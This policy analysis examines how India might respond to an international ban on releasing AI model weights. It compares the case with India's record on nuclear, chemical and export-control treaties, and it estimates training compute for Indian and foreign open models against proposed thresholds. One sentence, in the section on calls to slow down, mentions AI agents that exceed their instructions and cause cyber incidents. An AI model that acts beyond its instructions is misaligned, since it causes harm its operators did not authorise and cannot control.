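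India and other non-aligned countries had asked for a fair balance between the nuclear powers' obligations and everyone else's, and India decided the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) didn't provide one. In May 1998, just after testing nuclear weapons, the government told Parliament in a nuclear policy paper that it had refused to sign in order to keep its freedom of thought and action. It also complained that by extending the NPT indefinitely in 1995, members had left nuclear weapons in the hands of five countries. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later in 1998, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

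India also had a more practical reason to refuse the NPT, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Since principle and self-interest both favoured refusal, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is more relevant to AI. It forbids all members, including the five recognized nuclear powers, to carry out nuclear explosions. India had been calling for an end to testing since 1954, yet it blocked agreement on the text in Geneva and then voted against it at the UN, joined only by Bhutan and Libya. Indian diplomats objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament. They also pointed out that countries with decades of test data could keep improving their weapons through computer simulations and laboratory experiments, while a newcomer could not catch up.

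The same objection applies to a ban on releasing model weights. The ban would forbid every developer to publish a model above the threshold, but the American companies that lead the field could keep improving their models and selling access to them. The events of 1996 suggest that India might reject such a rule even if its wording were the same for everyone.

After its 1998 nuclear tests, India announced a voluntary moratorium on testing, which it has kept without signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

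### Chemical weapons and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same obligations on every member. Each must declare any chemical weapons it has, destroy them, and admit international inspectors, including to some civilian chemical plants. India signed the convention when it opened for signature in January 1993 and ratified it in 1996. In 1997 India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes, almost all sulphur mustard, which it finished destroying in 2009. Indian diplomats regularly praise the convention as non-discriminatory and recommend it as a model for nuclear disarmament.

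The stockpile came as a surprise, since India had signed a declaration with Pakistan in 1992 renouncing chemical weapons. That declaration did not provide for inspections. India later disclosed and destroyed the stockpile under a treaty that did, which is a good sign for verifying an AI agreement that includes India.

But chemical weapons were easy to give up. They added little to the security of a country that could build nuclear ones. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have hurt Indian chemical companies. Members may still make most of the same chemicals for peaceful purposes.

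India has never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although that treaty also has one rule for all its members. India supports the aim, but its position is that mines have a legitimate role in defending its long borders until something equally effective and affordable can replace them. So equal terms were enough for India to give up mustard gas, which it hardly wanted, but not mines, which its army relied on. Indian companies use open weights every day, so the mines are a better guide to how India would respond to a ban on releasing them, at least if the ban is broad enough to cover the models those companies need.

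### The export-control groups

The other major precedent began in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries outside the NPT that would not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities.

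In September 2008 the group made an exception for India. In exchange, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened the civilian ones to inspectors. The day before the decision, the foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated that India would keep its voluntary moratorium on testing and would not spread the technology for making bomb material to countries that lacked it. India thus gained access to nuclear trade without signing the NPT or turning its moratorium into a treaty obligation. It is still not a member of the group, largely because China objects to admitting a country outside the NPT.

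India did join three similar groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use technology in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018. None is based on a treaty. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each government makes its own decisions about export licences. India copies the agreed lists into its own export control list, SCOMET.

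Members of the missile group are supposed to be most reluctant to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. India had developed the BrahMos cruise missile with Russia, which was already a member. They gave it an official range of 290 kilometres, which kept Russia within the limit. After India joined, the two countries began extending the range.

A ban on releasing model weights is more like these groups' rules than the chemical convention, because it restricts passing a capability on to others rather than having it. India has accepted such restrictions, but only after it had built its own missiles and reactors and could expect easier trade in return. In AI, it still needs what other countries might stop supplying, as it once did with missiles and reactors.

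### What India signed at Bletchley and Seoul

India's early positions on AI were stricter than its recent ones. It signed the November 2023 Bletchley Park summit declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis for a defence think tank in New Delhi, recall that the summit also exposed a dispute over whether developers should be free to publish powerful models. Supporters of tighter controls thought the risks were too serious to allow it. The open-source community replied that leaving AI to a few profit-making companies could be just as harmful. India didn't need to take a side, and spoke instead about safety, trust and accountability.

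India went further in Seoul in May 2024, when it and 26 other countries committed in a joint ministerial statement to work out shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to Lele and Pradhan, these would include criteria for deciding when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks" without adequate safeguards. Negotiators of a ban on releasing model weights would first have to agree on something similar.

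The Seoul statement was voluntary and did not specify what should happen to a model that crossed a capability threshold. The summits then moved on to other subjects, with India's help. But India signed the statement, so an Indian negotiator who rejected the whole idea of a capability threshold would be contradicting it.

### BRICS on open source

At their July 2025 summit in Brazil, BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI, which contains the strongest support for open models that India has signed. It encourages "open-source development" and "resource-efficient, specialized, and open foundational models". Other developers build on foundational models, so this wording is much closer to endorsing open weights than the phrase "open-source AI applications" in the AI summit's February declaration.

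The leaders argued from both safety and fairness. They wrote that open science lets researchers and developers "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe AI systems, an argument Modi repeated in New Delhi seven months later. They also said that every country, at any stage of development, has "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". A ban on releasing weights would not formally remove that right, but it would make the right harder to exercise for countries that could not afford to train a large model.

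The statement does leave room for limits. It supports open-source development only "in line with national policies and priorities", and the open models it encourages are specialised and economical ones, not the largest. The leaders asked countries to deal with "both immediate and long-term risks" and to protect against malicious use. They recommended prudence on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, because a few actors might control it and make everyone else dependent on them. A release ban would not reduce that danger and could increase it.

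India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its summit that September. The leaders adopted a New Delhi Declaration, separate from the February declaration on AI with the same name. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the September declaration's main passage on AI, which calls for cooperation "in enhancing accessibility of AI resources while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability". Access need not mean downloadable models, and the passages in Mint and in The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) don't mention open source. But the leaders also committed to implementing their 2025 statement, so India has now backed that statement's language on open models twice, the second time as host.

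At the summit, Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI, according to an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer (MK, 2026, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*). India already depends on Chinese model weights but distrusts Chinese control of data, so it has reasons both to welcome the offer and to be careful with it.

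At the BRICS summit, Modi focused on who gets to make decisions. He called global governance a "pyramid of privilege", in which the countries at the bottom are affected by decisions they cannot shape, according to NDTV Profit's *BRICS Summit* (2026). The remark wasn't about AI in particular, but it restates India's old complaint about the NPT. In their declaration, reprinted in *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders asked for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions.

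### The United Nations

The 2025 BRICS statement puts the UN at the centre of AI governance, but India has been less enthusiastic at the UN itself. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Constantino Xavier, a researcher at a New Delhi think tank, calls India a reluctant participant in UN-centred approaches to technology and "at times an active opponent". He adds that India has sometimes sided with China and Russia to support rules that strengthen governments' control.

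India has accepted the UN's general resolutions on AI, which require little of it. Lele and Pradhan list two from 2024. The first, which the United States proposed, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and had 125 sponsors. The second, which China proposed, was about helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Members adopted both without a vote. In 2025 they also set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel can assess evidence about the dangers of open weights, but it has no power to restrict their release. It might suit India as a starting point if India wanted to settle the facts before discussing a ban.

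India has been much less accommodating about weapons. In December 2023 it was one of a handful of countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution that only asked for governments' views on autonomous weapons. It said the subject belonged in the talks already under way in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so any participant can block a result.

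India also did not join several non-binding declarations on military AI: the call to action from a conference in The Hague in 2023, the American political declaration of the same year, and the "blueprint for action" that 61 countries endorsed in Seoul in 2024. It did accept the BRICS guidelines on AI, but these "strictly refer" to civilian uses.

A rule on releasing weights would not stop the Indian army from using any model it could obtain, so India's refusals on military AI don't predict that it would reject such a rule. But they suggest that India would dislike an agreement that combined civilian release rules with limits on its armed forces, or gave foreign inspectors a reason to look at military systems.

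### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development of frontier models. Unnamed officials at India's IT ministry responded on 21 September, telling the Press Trust of India that the country was "not at the frontier end" of AI and so had no reason to pause its research (*No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, Business Standard, 2026). They added that "the issue is coming up with frontier models" and that India had never necessarily intended to build them.

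The officials were answering a question about the pace of research, not about whether developers should publish what they build. They rejected a pause for India and gave no opinion on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should slow down. If anything, their reasoning supports a limit confined to the frontier, since they placed the problem there. They accepted that the danger was real but chose to deal with it after the fact. They said the ministry was tightening the rules for reporting cyber incidents, including those caused by AI agents that exceed their instructions.

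Analysts in India mostly agreed with the ministry. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded a research institute, told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (*‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*) that restraint at home "would not stop global firms deploying AI to Indian customers" and would only hold back Indian companies and workers. He said the risk for most Indian workers was too little AI, not too much. His argument is sound against a pause that India adopted alone, but weaker against an international one. Kumari argues in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that a slowdown would delay abilities India is only beginning to develop.

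MK made the most developed case for the other side. He thought India had wasted its turn as BRICS host and wanted it to propose a temporary pause, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies and capability thresholds that would trigger further testing or a halt. Even this Indian supporter of strict limits raised the objection India had made to the NPT, insisting that the pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies "to preserve their lead".

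Chinese commentators reacted similarly. The state-run Global Times described the proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a plan to widen America's lead by restricting China and then negotiate a slowdown from a position of strength. Another state-affiliated outlet accused Anthropic of using safety to curb China's open-source models, according to *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, a column in The Indian Express. The columnist advised India to build its abilities at home.

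The United States and China have begun their own dialogue on AI. Xavier thinks a technology bargain between them would be India's "worst nightmare", because India fears that others are using new technologies to preserve the current international order and leave rising powers no room to grow. A ban on releasing model weights that came out of those talks would look to India much like the NPT, because the leading powers would have written it and other countries would learn the terms afterwards.

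### Weights are not stockpiles

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, has questioned the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. On 17 September he said that nuclear technology is "very physical", so it is much easier to imagine how to make it safe. He was talking about protecting users, not about treaties, but this difference between the technologies also affects what inspectors can do.

When India destroyed its mustard gas, inspectors could measure the stockpile and watch its destruction. No one can do this with a model's weights, because a copy fits on a few disks and looks like any other data. An agreement requiring governments to destroy every copy of a dangerous model would be nearly impossible to verify.

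Violations of a ban on releasing model weights would be easier to detect than a secret chemical weapons programme, which can go unnoticed for years. If an Indian company put a forbidden model on Hugging Face, people around the world would know within hours. But nobody could recall the model once thousands of people had downloaded it, whereas inspectors who find hidden chemical weapons can have them destroyed. A single violation could therefore defeat the purpose of the ban, and the government responsible could always claim that someone had stolen the file.

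Enforcement would therefore have to happen before release, with outsiders testing models inside the companies that made them. India has allowed inspectors into its chemical plants and civilian reactors, but not its military reactors. It would probably want a similar division between civilian and military AI, which would be hard to draw because the same model can answer a bank's customers and search an enemy's network for weaknesses.

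Weak verification alone might not keep India out of a treaty. India has belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1974, even though it has no inspectors, and has long supported adding them. But that treaty bans weapons India says it doesn't want, and India gives up very little by obeying it.

The comparison with the NPT is also imperfect, because a release ban would not set a cut-off date after which no newcomer could own a powerful model. India could still build one, use it and rent it out. But it would lose the chance to download one, which is the cheapest way for a country with limited money and chips to catch up. That is closer to India's complaint about the test ban, which let the leading countries keep what they had learned.

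If India judges AI limits as it judged that treaty, it may find a pause in frontier training easier to accept than a ban on release. A pause would also restrain the leading companies and, by the ministry's own account, would not affect India's research. A release ban would let those companies keep improving their models while Indian developers lost access to models made by others.

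## Which models a release threshold would catch

India would lose different things from a pause in training than from a ban on release, and both losses depend on where the threshold is set. The three largest Indian models with published weights fall far below the European Union's threshold, the main one already in law. A threshold ten times lower, which several treaty proposals have suggested, would still be above all three, though only narrowly above the largest. But it would catch several foreign models that Indian developers might want to build on.

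### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

Most thresholds measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer may still train such a model and publish its weights, but must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

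Treaty proposals are stricter. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Older models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), called for a moratorium on development above 10²⁴ FLOP.

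| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties | Extra duties, but no ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models | Ban | Weights already published stay usable |
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Nothing above the threshold left to release |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposed thresholds, from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI), and notes that international proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does. The highest proposal is 10,000 times the lowest, so an Indian negotiator who agreed to "a compute threshold" in principle would know almost nothing about how much India would be giving up.

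None of the rules in the table bans release alone, but negotiators of such a ban would probably borrow one of these numbers anyway.

### Estimating the compute behind a model

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter. The formula leaves out some computation, including the part that grows with the length of the text.

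EKA-1, a model from the start-up Soket, has 26.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Rediff. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by 6 gives an estimated training compute of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above MIRI's limit. But EKA-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* gives about 3.6 billion active parameters per token, which lowers the estimate to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the limit.

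The smaller number is the better estimate, because the model does no arithmetic with parameters it doesn't use for a token. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate about 20 times too high.

Soket's chip records could lead an inspector to a higher estimate. The final training run took about 794,000 hours on Nvidia H100s, which could have performed 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations if they had never been idle. The formula implies that they reached only 6% of that, which is low even though small sparse models use chips inefficiently and the formula misses some of the work. An inspector who knew only the chip-hours and assumed a more typical 40% would estimate 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and put EKA-1 over the limit.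 MIRI's draft counts the operations actually done, which favours Soket if inspectors accept its records.

The same method works for Sarvam's models and for foreign ones. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives 16 trillion training tokens for the 30B model and 12 trillion for the 105B model. *Sarvam 105b*, documentation from the cloud company Vultr, gives about 10.3 billion active parameters for the 105B model. The foreign figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the model page for *Solar Open2 250B*, and the news site NeuronFeed.

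| Open-weight model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | If all parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EKA-1 | India | 3.6 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 30B | India | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
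| Trinity Large | United States | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Inkling | United States | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

These estimates cover only initial training and could easily be off by a third, which matters for models near a threshold. Sarvam 105B is only 26% below 10²⁴ FLOP, and Sarvam also trained it with reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover. If a treaty counts that extra training, India's best open model could be illegal to release.

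The leading Chinese models also took well over 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Magic, an American start-up, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) to have matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, or half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's model would have taken roughly 8 × 10²⁴, just short of the EU threshold.

### Supervision below the limit

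Under MIRI's draft, Indian developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, even if it stayed below 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, and all three Indian models in the table are well above it.

Sarvam would have to report a planned run in advance and let officials examine all its code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the training site, and those from either country could refuse permission. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Soket's EKA-1 combines several recent designs, including layers that process long texts without the growing memory use of ordinary attention, so Soket might have had to wait for approval to use them.

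The United States and China would also be the first members of the treaty's governing council, each with a veto, though other countries could join. The director of the treaty's technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. In June 2026, S. Krishnan of MeitY complained about "abrupt cutoffs" by one foreign government, and this power would let an international official impose them too.

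India imports its GPUs, and if it refused to join the agreement, it could not buy AI chips from member countries. If it joined, it would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility, a rule that would cover most of the IndiaAI Mission's GPU supply.

The terms are better for India in one respect, because American and Chinese companies would also have to stop training larger models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They modelled the preamble of their proposed agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their training limit restricts the leading countries far more than that treaty does.

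Developers could also still adapt older models using little compute. Fractal's two training runs for Fathom took 176 hours on an H100, at most 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under MIRI's draft, Fractal could have done both runs without telling anyone.

### A trillion-parameter Indian model

BharatGen plans to eventually build a model with one trillion parameters. It has not published the number of active parameters or training tokens, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If the model resembled Inkling, it would use about 41 billion parameters for each token.

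- With 12 trillion training tokens, as for Sarvam 105B, it would need 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- With 45 trillion, as for Inkling, it would need 1.1 × 10²⁵.
- If it used all trillion parameters for every token, even 12 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²⁵.

All three versions exceed 10²⁴, and the last two also exceed the EU threshold. The first is the most plausible for a team with BharatGen's resources. Mint reports that BharatGen has received 1,400 GPUs through the Mission. If these are H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, they could finish the first run in about two months and the second in nearly eight. At the efficiency Soket seems to have achieved, even the first would take more than a year.

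Soket has similar plans on a shorter timetable. It aims to release a 120-billion-parameter model in the first quarter of 2027 and to attempt a trillion-parameter model later that year, according to *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. A 120-billion-parameter model with Sarvam 105B's proportions would take about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 12 trillion tokens and more than 10²⁴ FLOP on 15 trillion. Both dates are optimistic, since Soket has a team of about 20 people and, according to the same article, no paying customers yet.

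India's hardware is less of an obstacle than these plans suggest. The 4,096 H100s that the Mission gave Sarvam for six months could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of peak speed. Sarvam divided this compute among several models and experiments, but it could have passed even the EU threshold in 2025 or 2026 if it had used all of it on one model.

### Why a capability threshold could give a different answer

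Compute is only a proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That problem is smaller for a release ban, because the developer can test the finished model before deciding whether to release it.

Sarvam's models are further below any plausible capability limit than their compute suggests. In independent tests, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives the larger model 18 points on an index of general ability, compared with 33 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B and 23 for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size. Sarvam's own tests had put the 105B model about level with gpt-oss-120B. On a test of difficult programming and command-line work, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. That test measures skills closer to those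 needed for a cyberattack than a general knowledge test does, so a rule aimed at hacking ability would be unlikely to catch Sarvam.

A compute threshold can also block a model that a capability threshold would allow. OpenAI held gpt-oss below the capability frontier so that it could publish the weights safely. But training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned its release.

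Distillation creates a gap that matters a lot for India, because the formula counts the compute used to train the student model but not the compute used to train its teacher. A small Indian model could therefore learn dangerous skills from a large foreign one and stay far below any compute threshold. Fathom shows how little the last training step can cost, although it was trained on harmless mathematics.

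Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in about two years. Magic claims much faster progress. If its comparison is right, it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the estimated training compute for EKA-1. The company measured how well its model predicted text, not whether it could complete tasks, and it has an interest in impressing investors. Even so, a treaty with a permanent compute threshold would soon miss dangerous models, while repeatedly lowering the threshold would eventually catch ordinary Indian ones.

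A capability threshold would avoid this, but it would require good tests that are completed before release. In its technical report, Soket presents EKA-1's weights as available but promises to add agentic and safety results once reinforcement learning is complete. Soket is developing the model for cybersecurity and defence, among other uses. Nothing suggests that EKA-1 is dangerous, but a capability threshold would require Soket to show that it isn't before releasing the weights, and India's safety institute currently has no power to demand that evidence.

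### Three separate costs

**Indian models banned.** A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch no model India has published. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also spare Sarvam's two models and EKA-1 if inspectors counted active parameters and ignored later reinforcement learning, but it would catch all three if they counted total parameters. A threshold of 10²³, as in one of the older treaty proposals, would catch all three under any counting method. Under a release ban, the developers could still sell access to these models, but they would lose the attention and outside help that published weights bring. Soket, for instance, published EKA-1 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 1 December 2026, the same day Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* reported the company's first large investment.

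The largest immediate loss would be foreign open models. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from publishing successors to any of the foreign models in the table, or to DeepSeek's. It would also cover surprisingly small models. A model that uses all 24 billion of its parameters for each token, like the Mistral model behind Sarvam-M, crosses 10²⁴ after about 7 trillion training tokens, fewer than Soket used for EKA-1. A threshold of 10²⁵ would hurt India much less because it would still allow models as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under either threshold, copies already downloaded would fall further behind closed models each year.

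Sarvam says it is ready to train "significantly larger" models, and any model needing about 35% more compute than its 105B model would cross 10²⁴ FLOP. A release ban would mostly hurt Indian startups and universities, which could only rent such a model, and BharatGen's part in Project Tapestry. MIRI's training limit would prevent Sarvam and BharatGen from building such models without a special exemption. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but not specifically for languages that large models handle badly.

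India could keep every model it has made so far and still lose the foreign weights its developers rely on to make the next ones, which would partly undo the benefit of keeping its own.

### When a threshold would start to matter

A compute threshold of 10²⁴ would catch foreign models immediately. It would probably catch an Indian one in 2027, if Soket or Sarvam keeps to its plans. At 10²⁵, the first Indian model caught would most likely be a trillion-parameter one, and that would happen in late 2027 at the earliest and quite possibly years later.

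The date for a capability threshold depends on how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This gap between countries roughly tracks the gap between closed and open models, because American companies lead in closed models and Chinese companies publish most of the best open ones. Inkling, the highest-scoring American open model when it was released, scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index but trailed the top Chinese releases on some tests, according to NeuronFeed.

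Suppose a treaty banned the release of any model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. With a six-month lag, a comparable open model would have been due around October 2026. The ban would therefore affect foreign open models almost as soon as governments agreed to it.

Indian models will take much longer to reach the threshold. When Sarvam published its weights in March 2026, its larger model scored well below gpt-oss-120B, then seven months old. If gpt-oss was about six months behind the best closed models, Sarvam was more than a year behind them. On that basis, no Indian model would match Mythos Preview before mid-2027. The real date is probably later, since Sarvam was far below gpt-oss and Indian teams have small budgets, although distillation from a strong foreign model could bring it forward. For a year or more, then, such a ban would affect India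 only by blocking the release of foreign weights.

### What experts want India to accept

Proposals for India mostly concern access, and few mention a threshold. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative two months before the New Delhi summit, recommends that the summit's final declaration commit signatories to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licensing. The proposed commitment was part of a larger plan for public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payments system, with an Indian supercomputing centre as its first hub. The declaration that governments adopted contains no such commitment.

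The Oxford proposal is mostly compatible with a release ban. Under it, the shared infrastructure would prioritise "resource-efficient baseline models", which would fall below most thresholds, and it includes a warning that openness could spread risks as well as benefits. It also suggests borrowing from medicine, where patent holders have pooled their rights or charged poorer countries less. For AI, that could mean cheap licences for closed models, which would compensate India for some of what it lost under a ban. India could have signed the clause and later accepted a threshold of 10²⁵, provided the clause didn't include a promise to publish every model.

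In *Act now to secure India's access to the latest AI models*, published in Mint in October 2025, Matthan (2025) said he had supported open weights but lost confidence in them after reading OpenAI's safety paper for gpt-oss. The paper explained why the company had kept the model below the frontier. If there was no other way to make a published model safe, he wrote, the long-term consequences for Indian developers would be "grim".

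Matthan's worry is well founded even without a treaty, because a company that holds back its best weights for safety causes the second of India's three losses. Chinese developers have so far spared India most of that loss by publishing strong models, but Alibaba has already kept one of its better video models closed. If more companies do the same, India would lose less from a release ban than it would today, and guaranteed access to closed models would be worth more.

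MIRI's researchers offer the least to India specifically. They expect most countries to follow once the United States and China agree, encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Some countries that refuse would face sanctions. The researchers acknowledge that countries with large economies or armies will join only if the terms suit their interests, and they leave seats on the governing council open to negotiation. India would have a strong claim to a seat, and if it came with a veto, India could block later changes to the thresholds, including any that lowered the limit enough to cover its own models.
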